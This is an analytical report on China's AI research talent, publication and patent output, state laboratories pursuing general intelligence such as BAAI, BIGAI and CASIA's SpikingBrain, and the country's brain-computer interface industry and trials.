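Most counts of AI talent are based on who publishes at NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference, which accepts about a quarter of submissions. The number of NeurIPS authors who had studied in China rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018, but most of them lived abroad (MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*). MacroPolo (2019), the Chicago think tank that made this count, found few of them at the very top. Of the 113 authors whose 2018 papers the conference chose for a talk, 10 were Chinese.

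The think tank then built the Global AI Talent Tracker. Its researchers sampled 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 and looked up where each had earned a first degree, gone to graduate school and found work. They used the country of the first degree as a rough proxy for nationality. They repeated the exercise for 2022. The think tank has since closed, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers 10,280 authors from NeurIPS 2025.

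| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree in China | 29% | 47% | nearly 60% |
| Of those, work or study in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| All authors working or studying in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| All authors working or studying in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |

The 2019 column and the 47% come from the older tracker, and the rest from the new study. In the older tracker, the 2022 shares were 28% for China and 42% for the United States, so small differences between columns mean little. The Economist sampled 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference and found a smaller Chinese lead of 37% to 32%.

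Multiplying the first two rows gives almost exactly the third: 29% times 37% is 11% in 2019, and 59% times 69% is 41% in 2025. China's share of leading researchers nearly quadrupled because the proportion who studied in China doubled and the proportion of that group working there nearly doubled. Since the product almost equals China's total share, researchers with foreign first degrees can make up only a tiny part of its 41%, whereas at least three-fifths of the authors at American institutions took their first degrees abroad.

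The state deserves much of the credit for the first change because it paid for the universities. The second has more causes. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reports that Damien Ma describes it as both push and pull, with the pull coming from a "formidable" Chinese industry that includes DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The push came largely from Washington.

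Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in America stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, 10 had moved to Chinese institutions and 3 had gone elsewhere. But America now attracts a smaller share of new Chinese researchers, and even a few returnees can matter. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot AI.

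The conference is an imperfect sample. Chinese academics need top conference papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little. Someone who leaves Stanford for OpenAI may no longer be counted, which makes America look weaker than it is. 虎嗅网's *全球AI人才数据图引发热议* (2026) discusses two charts of such data that spread online in China, and argues that the trend they show is real but does not prove that Chinese AI as a whole is ahead.

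Broader headcounts vary so much that they are hard to use. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, but 47% of the Chinese group are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Without students, China would have about 2.8 times as many researchers as the United States, rather than 3.6 times. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States under a much looser definition. It also reports that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but the data for that ranking exclude China.

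### Recruitment and travel limits

China's best-known offer to researchers abroad is the Qiming Plan, a successor to the Thousand Talents Plan of 2008. It provides salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing. Among NeurIPS authors from China with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

Returnees are still a minority of China's researchers. Of every 100 authors with Chinese first degrees, about 60 continued their studies at home and perhaps 40 left. If 28% of those 40 came back, returnees make up 11 of the roughly 68 now working in China, or about a sixth. The Qiming Plan doesn't account for all of these returns, because companies also recruit researchers from abroad. Ant Group, Kuaishou and others set up booths at NeurIPS 2025 to recruit returnees, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a prominent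 researcher, from OpenAI (KrASIA reports both).

Cities also compete for researchers. Zhuhai, near Macau, gives recent graduates a free flat for a year, then cuts their rent by 70% in the second year and 50% in the third. Part of Shanghai offers founders rent-free office space for up to three years. These offers probably move people between Chinese cities more than they add to the national total.

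Foreigners have been much harder to attract. Shenzhen has simplified its visas for skilled foreigners, and in October 2025 the central government introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) relayed a study that found China was still struggling to recruit foreign researchers despite special visas and grants. De Garis doubted in 2007 that researchers would move to China. He seems to have been roughly right about foreigners, but Chinese graduates have stayed for good jobs and to be near their families.

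The state also tries to keep important people in the country. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and other press reports described DeepSeek holding some employees' passports. Officials have published no general rule, so it is unclear how many people these limits affect. The limits may protect trade secrets and stop foreign companies from poaching staff, but they also bring back the isolation that Goertzel listed as an obstacle in 2009 and give Chinese researchers abroad another reason not to return.

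### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is a good test of whether China needed foreign experts. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, covers the 223 people credited on the company's first five major papers. Zegart and Johnston looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that records the institutions authors list on their publications. They found profiles for 211 of the 223 and affiliations for 201.

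Of those 201 people, 111 (55%) had listed only Chinese institutions throughout their careers. Another 49 (24%) had listed an American one at some point, but 31 of the 49 had done so for just one year. Only four people appeared never to have studied or worked in China. The 31 people who contributed to all five papers had more experience abroad than the rest. Half of the 28 with known affiliations had been at an institution outside China, including eight at one in the United States.

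These figures are approximate because the catalogue often confuses people with the same name. It links DeepSeek's authors to American institutions including Pfizer, the biotechnology company Amgen and a children's hospital in Boston. It also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China. Such errors create foreign careers that never happened, so the true share of authors trained wholly in China is probably above 55%. Some errors go the other way, since a student who took a master's degree abroad without publishing there would appear never to have left. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to the R1 model held a foreign degree.

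The mistaken matches also weaken the study's finding that DeepSeek's team was "not so green after all". Zegart and Johnston report that the 31 regular authors had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the team behind OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's most senior group with OpenAI's whole list. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249, and any citations that belong to namesakes inflate that figure.

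A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added the papers on V3.2 and V4, bringing the total to 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged at 53.5% (145 of 271). Among authors who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in America were no more likely to stay there.

Goertzel's condition fails if it means that foreigners had to run China's laboratories. DeepSeek had almost no foreigners, and almost none of China's leading researchers are foreign. A weaker version holds up better, because he wanted foreigners mainly for their knowledge of research and how to organise it, and some of that knowledge reached China through returnees like Yang, published papers and Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Goertzel expected a lack of foreign research leaders to keep China from leading, but its shortage of chips explains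 much better why it doesn't lead.

### Papers, citations and patents

China produces more AI research than the United States by most measures of quantity, but American work still leads on several measures of influence. Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
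| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations to AI patents, 2010 to 2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Posters at the ICLR conference, 2026 | about 40% | about 30% |
| Talks at the ICLR conference, 2026 | about 30% | about 40% |

The paper counts include only work in English, which understates China's output, and they don't identify a country for 39% of papers. Dividing the share of citations by the share of papers suggests that an American paper attracts about 1.5 times as many citations as a Chinese one. The difference is shrinking among the most-cited papers. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the top 100 and China had 33. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.

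The last two rows come from AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). Only 4% of papers at ICLR, another leading conference, get a talk, and the rest are posters. Reviewers therefore choose American work for talks more often, though they may also favour authors or topics they know. Universities produce much of the Chinese work. Tsinghua University alone had 332 papers at one major conference in 2026, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

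Patents are the weakest evidence. For years, Chinese local governments paid companies to obtain them. The central government later told them to phase out the payments by 2025. Ten years after publication, 44% of Chinese AI patents still have no citation from a later patent, compared with 19% of American ones. Part of that difference arises because American applicants are legally required to disclose the relevant earlier inventions they know about, so they cite more, and inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country.

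None of these counts is a good measure of work on frontier models. Companies working without universities built 92% of the notable AI models of 2025 in Stanford's data, but they wrote only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. A laboratory that finds a better way to train models now has good reason to keep it secret. Paper counts are a reasonable guide to the strength of a country's universities and the supply of people its companies can hire, but not to which country's companies have the best unpublished methods. Stanford's data list 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones.

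### Do deference and conformity suppress original research?

The deference to seniors that worried Goertzel could hurt AI research by leading to many competent papers but few new directions. A doctoral student who thinks the professor's approach is wrong might keep quiet and work on a small extension of it. If the extension gets published and the student gets a job, the student's own students may in time do the same.

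China does better on ICLR posters than on talks, and better on number of papers than on citations per paper. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argues that Chinese universities were still "diffusing, not innovating" around 2021, when they mostly adapted American language models to Chinese. It adds that the influential papers from China generally came from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory.

That laboratory is also a problem for the cultural explanation. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues there invented residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output so that the layer only has to learn a correction. This made training networks with over a hundred layers practical, and nearly all large models now use the idea. By *Nature*'s count, their paper is the most cited of the century. He had studied at Tsinghua and earned his doctorate in Hong Kong. If researchers raised and educated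 in China could do this in Beijing for an American employer, the obstacle elsewhere was more likely to be management and incentives than culture. However, Microsoft could choose the best applicants, so the comparison is imperfect.

More recent inventions came from Chinese companies. When a language model generates a reply, it stores numbers for every earlier word to use in producing the next one, and these numbers take up scarce chip memory. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the numbers for each word into a much shorter list. The company reported that its V2 model needed 93% less memory for these numbers than its previous model. The French developer Mistral later used a design very similar to DeepSeek's for Mistral Large 3.

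DeepSeek also developed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a way of training models to reason. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. How strongly it does so depends on

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Older methods trained a second large model to judge how good an answer was, and GRPO saves that computation. Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle have both used GRPO or variants of it.

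Award juries abroad have also recognised Chinese work. A team from Peking University and ByteDance won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2024 for a new way of generating images, and Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers in 2025, according to AI World. None of the three papers honoured at ICLR 2026 came from a Chinese institution, but that is too small a sample to show a trend.

After this, it is hard to argue that Chinese researchers can't do original work, but it is still plausible that they improve on directions others opened. GRPO simplifies a method OpenAI published in 2017, and R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason at length worked. But a lab that was short of chips or bound by redemption clauses would follow others in much the same way, however outspoken its staff were.

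Nobody appears to have measured deference inside Chinese AI laboratories and compared it with the laboratories' output. One could follow researchers as they move between Chinese and American employers, or compare Chinese companies that have similar staff and computing power but different management. DeepSeek would be an obvious company to include because Liang has said that anyone there with an idea can use its chips without asking for approval. This is close to the freedom Goertzel thought foreigners would have to bring.

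## State laboratories and other routes to general intelligence

Some of China's AI researchers work in laboratories that governments founded to pursue general intelligence. A few of these laboratories are trying routes other than large language models, such as programs modelled on the brain or agents that learn through a body. Their published results are well below those of the best language models, and several of the alternatives themselves start from a language model. The state laboratories have probably done more for Chinese AI by training people and gathering data that private companies, especially Zhipu, later used than through these alternatives.

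### The main institutes

Most of the details here on the institutes' founding and early work come from the 2022 survey by CSET.

| Institute | Founded | Backers | Aim | A concrete result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | 2018 | Beijing city, science ministry | "Strong" AI that draws on brain science | Wudao 2.0, a language and image model with 1.75 trillion parameters (2021) |
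| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | 2018 | Guangdong province, Shenzhen city | Networks and computing, later large models | Pangu-α, a language model with 200 billion parameters (2021) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai city | General-purpose models and AI for science | Intern-S1, a model for scientific work (2025) |
| Beijing Institute for General AI (BIGAI) | 2020 | Beijing city, science ministry | A unified theory of intelligence and a general agent | Tong Tong, a simulated child (2024) |
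| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) | 1956 | Central government | Large models and brain-inspired AI | Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and sound (2021) |
| Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2014 | Central government, Shanghai city | Mapping the brain and computing in similar ways | Two cloned macaques (2018) |

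BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory committed to large models well before ChatGPT. BAAI's Wudao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, though it used only some of them on any one input. Peng Cheng trained Pangu-α with Huawei and Peking University on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips, which showed that large models could be built without Nvidia chips. Neither laboratory turned its head start into a leading product. 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026) describes how BAAI has since broadened its work from the Wudao models to a programme that links AI with the physical world and the life sciences.

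Shanghai AI Laboratory stays closer to the mainstream. Its researchers made Intern-S1 by adding a vision system to Qwen3, a language model that Alibaba had released for anyone to use, and training the result on a large amount of scientific data.

The largest budget on record is for brain science. *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) reports that the Center for Excellence in Brain Science set up a research park in Shanghai in 2018 with $1.5 billion for brain-inspired AI, and that the park's backers promised another $2.85 billion in 2020. The two sums total about half the capital of the national AI fund. But parks like this usually also pay for land and buildings, and this one uses cloned monkeys to study the brain, so a good part of the money probably supports work only loosely related to AI.

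BIGAI comes closest to being a state AGI project. The World Robot Conference's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a non-profit that works with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, ran a computer vision laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for 18 years, partly on American military grants, before returning to China in 2020. CSET's profile reports that he recruited about 30 top scientists trained in America and Britain, and told senior officials that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era weapons programme. He planned for a staff of 1,000, which is large for an institute but much smaller than the weapons programme, which mobilised whole ministries.

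### Why some researchers want another route

Zhu has argued since late 2022 that large language models will not lead to AGI. In Tencent Tech's *朱松纯* (2026), a July interview, he says they learn statistical links between words without understanding the physical world, causes or people's intentions. He has called them a "brain in a vat" and compared developing them to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. He thinks making them larger raises their scores without teaching them to think, like giving a student more exam papers in advance.

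Zhu concedes that the models have become better at conversation and at using tools. They have also improved greatly at mathematics and programming since he first made the argument, which counts against the view that the method is near its limit. He may still be right about social understanding or learning from few examples. Both sides have a financial interest in the dispute, since Zhu needs to fund his institute and the companies he criticises have shares to sell.

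His doubts are common in China. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a body of opinion that affects research policy. Brain-inspired AI is the oldest alternative. A brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn a new object from one or two examples, so copying how it works seems sensible. Brain science was a national research priority in 2006, nine years before AI first appeared in a ministry notice. In 2018 the National Natural Science Foundation made AI a separate funding category, with nine subcategories for brain-inspired work.

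Hannas and Chang also cite a survey in which 74% of Chinese AI scientists expected brain-inspired AI to lead to general AI, as did 83% of specialists in that field. The survey predates ChatGPT, and many respondents may have changed their minds since. One of the 30 institutes Hannas and Chang counted is a Fujian provincial laboratory for brain-like systems in Xiamen, which looks like a continuation of the work de Garis began there.

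### How a brain-inspired language model works

CASIA's SpikingBrain models are a good test because their developers published detailed scores. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, and *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second, which has 5 billion parameters. Both versions change how a language model stores text in memory and how its artificial neurons pass on signals.

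An ordinary model compares each new word with every earlier word. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the work, which becomes very expensive for a text of several million words. In three-quarters of its layers, SpikingBrain2.0 replaces this comparison with a running summary of fixed size:

new memory = old memory + (key of the new word × value of the new word)

The key is a list of numbers that works like a label, and the value is the content stored under it. To use the memory, the model multiplies it by a query, another list of numbers that picks out matching labels. Computation now grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the memory blurs details because its size is fixed. To reduce the blurring, the designers split the memory into sections and update only the most relevant ones. The remaining quarter of the layers use the exact text, but only a few selected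 blocks of it.

The second change makes SpikingBrain's signals resemble those of biological neurons, which build up charge and fire a pulse when it crosses a threshold. SpikingBrain turns each signal into a whole number of pulses. A signal of 2.7 might become three pulses, so the chip adds the next connection's strength three times instead of multiplying. A signal near zero produces no pulse and requires no computation. About 64% of the possible pulses in SpikingBrain2.0 never occur. In a simulation, a chip designed for pulses used 46.5% less power than one doing ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, but normal graphics processors can't achieve this saving.

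The CASIA team built the model from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, swapping in the new parts and retraining it to imitate the original. The language version took 4,656 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which would cost roughly $10,000 to rent.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | SpikingBrain2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 62.1 | 65.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.2 | 81.2 |
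| Finding information in long texts (RULER) | 62.3 | 50.9 |
| Average of eight tests | 69.6 | 66.3 |

SpikingBrain2.0 keeps about 95% of Qwen3-4B's average score, and it starts answering in a tenth of the time when given a text of 4 million tokens (words or parts of words). But its biggest loss among the scores compared is on long texts, which the new design is meant to handle. The gap also widens after both models are trained to follow instructions, with SpikingBrain2.0 scoring 52 against 72 on a harder mathematics test and 71 against 87 on programming. Pan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small amount of training data, a plausible but unproven explanation.

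These results show that a language model can process long texts with less computation, but they don't demonstrate a new kind of intelligence. The parts that save the most time are also used outside brain-inspired research. Moonshot AI developed the method for selecting blocks of text, and other companies use running summaries in their models. The team also made the neurons less brain-like by removing the gradual leak of charge found in standard neuron models, because the leak made training unstable. SpikingBrain2.0 is very small by current standards. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, 560 times as many.

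The first SpikingBrain did more for Chinese self-reliance than the second. Pan and colleagues trained a 76-billion-parameter version on hundreds of chips from the Chinese company MetaX and kept the training stable for weeks. The team reported the second version's training time in hours on Nvidia chips.

### Zhu's "small data, big task"

Most AI developers use large amounts of data to teach a system a set of tasks. Zhu instead wants an agent that learns from little data because it has its own reasons to act. In a 2017 essay, he compared a parrot, which repeats what it hears, with a crow that learns to drop nuts in front of cars so that the wheels crack them. The crow is hungry, so it watches how cars move and works out a plan without being given thousands of examples.

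His framework describes an agent in three parts. C is its cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. U is its abilities, such as seeing, moving and speaking. V is its values, which determine what it wants. An AGI agent would handle unlimited tasks, set its own tasks, and know why it was doing them.

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), for example, describes an agent living in a simulated home with 94 objects. The agent has seven built-in values, each with a weight, including a drive to keep hunger, energy and comfort in balance. An agent that gives this drive a heavy weight would tend to look for food when hungry, while another might tidy up first. The researchers fixed the values and possible actions in advance, so the agent chooses its own goals, but only within a small, prepared world.

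BIGAI's main demonstration is Tong Tong, a simulated girl who acts without waiting for instructions. The team rated the first version, in January 2024, at the level of a three- or four-year-old, and now rates some of her abilities at the level of a five- or six-year-old. Version 3.0 appeared in March 2026 with better spatial and social skills. The institute bases these ratings on its own tests, so they can't be compared with a language model's scores. Tencent Tech also mentions coverage of the project in *Science*. At least one such article, BIGAI's *AI gets a mind of its own*, carries a note that BIGAI and Peking University supported it, so it is closer to advertising than to an independent assessment.

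Published results from BIGAI's simulator are more modest. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual world with 115 indoor scenes and a town. One test involved searching several rooms and collecting paper balls from the floor. An agent trained by trial and error succeeded in 60% of its attempts, while human players succeeded every time and needed fewer steps. The agent bumped into furniture, got stuck in narrow spaces and had trouble moving between rooms. It was a baseline trained with a standard method, not Tong Tong, so its score shows how hard the test is rather than how good BIGAI's best agent is. A score for Tong Tong on the same test would be much more informative than an equivalent human age.

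In August 2026 BIGAI showed a robot, Tongxiaoyu, that it says runs the same architecture as Tong Tong. *“通小宇”“通像”亮相* (韩, 2026) reports that the robot gave a slide presentation, answered questions when the audience interrupted, and then picked up where it had stopped. An ordinary language model with a microphone could do much the same, so the demonstration is weak evidence for Zhu's route in particular, though moving the software from a simulation to a physical robot is a real step.

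### Do robots offer a route to general intelligence?

Embodied AI has a wider following than Zhu's framework. Its supporters argue that a child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, while a system trained on text learns only how people use the word. A robot also gets immediate feedback on its mistakes, such as when it drops a cup.

However, people born with severe paralysis can develop normal intelligence, so moving a body can't be strictly necessary for humans. Collecting enough data is also a practical problem. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record about 6 million hours of experience in a year, while people upload that much video to YouTube in roughly eight days. Video doesn't record forces or intentions, so an hour of robot data is more useful, but probably not by enough to make up the difference. Simulators can speed up data collection, and TongSIM can run 48 environments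 at once, but skills learned in simulation often fail in a real room.

The state is helping to collect this data. In January 2025 a state-backed centre in Shanghai opened a training ground for about 100 humanoid robots, where human operators guide them through tasks and record the movements. This should help Chinese companies build useful machines, but a robot that can only fold laundry is not progress toward general intelligence.

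In practice, the two routes are merging. Many robots now use a model trained on text and images to decide what to do, and separate software to control their movements. BAAI built RoboBrain 2.0 on another of Alibaba's Qwen models. Embodied AI may well supply something that language models lack, but it seems more likely to extend them than replace them.

### What 850 papers can prove

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) examines whether Chinese scientists are really working towards AGI. The analysts chose a dozen topics they thought relevant, such as memory, reasoning, imagination and artificial emotion, and searched Chinese- and English-language journals for papers from 2018 to 2022. They found about 500 and removed those that were purely neuroscience.

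The analysts then scored each remaining paper, giving two points for a specialist's approval and one each for a good journal, a national funder, many citations and many downloads. About a third earned the three points needed to count as "interesting". The analysts looked up other work by those papers' authors, searched conferences and institutes' websites, and removed irrelevant papers by hand. They ended up with 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors at 370 Chinese institutions. Because the papers covered every topic on the list, the analysts concluded that China's effort was "genuine".

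The study supports a limited version of this claim. Many capable Chinese scientists work on these problems, and national funders pay for some of the research. But only 61 of the 850 papers, or 7%, discuss AGI itself. The rest are about possible components of it, and a researcher can study memory or computer vision with no interest in AGI. The analysts excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars, so the 850 can't be used to estimate how much of Chinese AI research has this aim. They also didn't compare China with other countries, and a similar search of American papers might have found just as many.

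CSET's figure for Beijing is also too high, though the city is still clearly the main centre. The study attributes 587 papers, about 70% of the total, to five institutions there. This figure is the sum of the five institutions' separate counts, so a paper that two of them worked on is counted twice. Joint papers are common, since the 370 institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, which implies an average of 1.7 institutions per paper.

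A more basic objection is that publications show interest, not capability. A paper on machine curiosity shows that researchers studied the subject, but not that their machine would do anything useful outside the experiment. Capability can also develop without published papers. The study did not focus particularly on large language models, and its search ended before DeepSeek, China's most successful AGI company, was founded in 2023. CSET acknowledges that countries keep strategic research secret, that outsiders can't reproduce its specialists' choices, and that copying human thought may not be the fastest route to general intelligence.

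### The Wuhan programme

State institutes are trying the embodied approach on the whole of Wuhan, an industrial city in central China. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) describes two projects in the same high-tech zone. The first is a "general artificial intelligence platform" for local industry, which CASIA, Huawei and the zone's administration announced in May 2021. CSET's 2022 survey reports that Huawei assumed in its investment plan that general AI would arrive by 2030, followed by a superintelligence that improves itself. The second project is an AI institute that Peking University and the city created in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist.

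Zhu's institute is building a simulator of society. The developers combine data on individuals, groups and public services to create simulated people with needs and values in a three-dimensional city. They let these people interact and watch what happens when, for example, a policy changes. Officials could use the results to plan services, track population flows or get early warning of trouble. According to CSET, the developers intend the system to learn from the city it helps to run, so that wider use makes it more intelligent and therefore more useful.

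The simulator reached version 1.0 in October 2024, and in March 2025 a BIGAI researcher said it created a virtual society of millions of people. The first project is measured by customers. By September 2024 the city's AI computing centre served 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 applications. These figures are evidence that Wuhan uses a lot of AI, but they don't show that any system there has become more general through contact with the city, which is the claim that matters for AGI.

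The computing centre that serves these companies is also small. Its 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10^17 operations a second, equal the peak speed of about 400 Nvidia H100s. At realistic efficiency, it would take about seven months to repeat the training of DeepSeek's 2024 model V3. Wuhan has other centres, and officials expected 30,000 petaflops across the city's networks in 2025, but that capacity is spread over many sites and users.

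Research on the ideas behind the simulator has continued since March 2025, when CSET's account ends. BIGAI has presented Tong Tong 3.0 and its robot, and in July 2026 Zhu called social intelligence the last barrier to AGI. Progress in Wuhan would be more convincing if the developers tested the system on unfamiliar problems before and after a year of use. Without such a test, it is hard to defend CSET's view that the programme might matter far more than DeepSeek's early work. A related social simulator from Tsinghua University, which CSET cites as a sign of wider interest, uses language models to run its simulated people, so even the alternative to language models depends partly on them in this case.

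### What the institutes gave private companies

Zhipu is the company that owes the most to a state institute. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor whose laboratory Zhipu grew out of, led BAAI's Wudao project while the company was still young. The 2022 paper that introduced GLM, the design Zhipu's models are named after, lists BAAI among its authors' institutions. Zhipu and Tsinghua then trained GLM-130B largely on English web text and on Chinese text that BAAI had collected for Wudao. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that Tang told staff in July that the company would start a new AGI research programme.

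Moonshot's link is weaker. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, co-wrote the GLM paper and had worked with Tang as a student, but he started Moonshot in 2023 with private investors. There is very little evidence of such a link for DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push* suggests only that Zhejiang Lab, a state laboratory in Hangzhou, "may be connected" to the company. DeepSeek seems to have benefited far more from public universities, which trained much of its staff, than from any AGI institute.

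State laboratories also give away tools. BAAI's BGE models, which help software find relevant passages in large collections of text, are popular well beyond China, and Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a set of tests for comparing models. These tools save developers time, but a company of DeepSeek's size could build its own.

By 2025 much of the help was going from companies to state laboratories. CASIA built SpikingBrain from an Alibaba model and a Moonshot method, and Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 from another Alibaba model. The state institutes mattered most around 2020 to 2022, when few Chinese investors would pay for large language models and a typical research grant of 700,000 yuan was too small to cover them. BAAI gave Tang's group more data, colleagues and computing power than a university laboratory could easily have found.

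## Brain-computer interfaces and genetic enhancement

China's state laboratories are trying to build intelligent machines. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which let a computer read brain signals, and genetic enhancement could instead change what people can do. The Chinese government promotes BCIs with targets, money and quick approvals, but it treats implanting a gene-edited embryo as a crime. In 2026 it allowed a company to sell a brain implant for paralysed patients.

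### How the devices read brain signals

An electrode can detect the voltage changes when nearby neurons fire. Non-invasive devices use electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The skull blurs the signals, so each electrode picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. That is enough to tell whether someone is drowsy or imagining moving the left hand rather than the right, but not much more.

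Implants sit closer to the neurons than devices worn outside the head. Some rest on the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without touching brain tissue. Others have fine threads that enter the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and can record single neurons. These give the most detail, but they can damage tissue, and scarring may weaken the signal over the years.

The software has to learn what each patient's signals mean. The patient imagines a movement many times while the computer records, and the software works out how much weight to give each recording channel. A simple version for moving a cursor is

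horizontal speed = (weight 1 × activity on channel 1) + (weight 2 × activity on channel 2) + …

with a second sum for vertical speed. More channels generally allow finer control. NEO, the Chinese implant now on sale, only has to detect that the patient is trying to grasp something, and a powered glove then closes the hand. Eight channels are enough for that.

| Device | Country | Position of electrodes | Channels | Patients |
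|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | China | On the dura | 8 | 14 commercial implants by 5 December 2026, plus trials |
| Beinao-1 | China | On the dura | 128 | 16 to nearly 30 by mid-2026 |
| StairMed's first implant | China | In the cortex | 64 | Trials since March 2025 |
| Neuralink's N1 | United States | In the cortex | 1,024 | 21 by January 2026 |
| Synchron's Stentrode | United States | In a blood vessel | 16 | 10 in its first two trials |

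### What the ministries want

Seven government bodies set national targets in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025). By 2027, they want electrodes, chips and complete devices to reach "internationally advanced levels" and two or three industrial clusters to form. By 2030, they want China to have two or three globally influential companies and to rank among the world's leaders. The targets don't specify a number of patients or how well devices should work, so officials will find it easy to declare success.

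The new Five-Year Plan also lists BCIs as a future industry, alongside quantum technology, embodied AI and nuclear fusion. A Chinese expert forecast that week that BCIs could be in widespread use within three to five years, according to Reuters' *China could see widespread use of brain-computer tech in 3-5 years* (2026). Local officials have been more ambitious. Shanghai wants one cluster in the southwest of the city to have 10 industry leaders by 2030, according to China Daily's *Shanghai gears up to sharpen BCI edge* (2026), although "industry leader" may be a weaker standard than the ministries' "globally influential".

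State investors have followed, as they did with AI and chips. The national venture capital fund has preliminary agreements to invest in BCIs, and a Beijing fund has set aside 1 billion yuan for direct investment in BCIs and other future industries. The national fund's 20-year life suits implants, which need years of trials before anyone can sell them.

The total invested in BCI companies is less clear. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026), from the state-run China Economic Net, reports 104 funding rounds worth 9.37 billion yuan between 2013 and May 2026. Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026) reports 99 deals worth 9.5 billion yuan between January and mid-September 2026 alone. Both figures come from the same database. Both could be right only if investors made nearly as many deals in under nine months as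 in the previous 13 years, so the second count probably uses a broader definition of the industry. By either count, investment rose sharply in 2026.

### Trials and patients

China's first clinical trial of electrodes inside the brain began in March 2025, when surgeons in Shanghai operated on a man who had lost all four limbs in an electrical accident. Within weeks he could play chess and racing games on a computer by thinking about moving. The company StairMed developed the implant with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Neuralink had put its implant in a first patient 14 months earlier, and American academics had started similar trials in 2004.

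Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work* that, by July 2026, three people with severe paralysis could move a cursor with StairMed's device. The company says several patients have returned to work. One of them now makes phone calls for an online shopping business. That is a real gain for him, but three users chosen by the manufacturer are little evidence of how well the device works in general.

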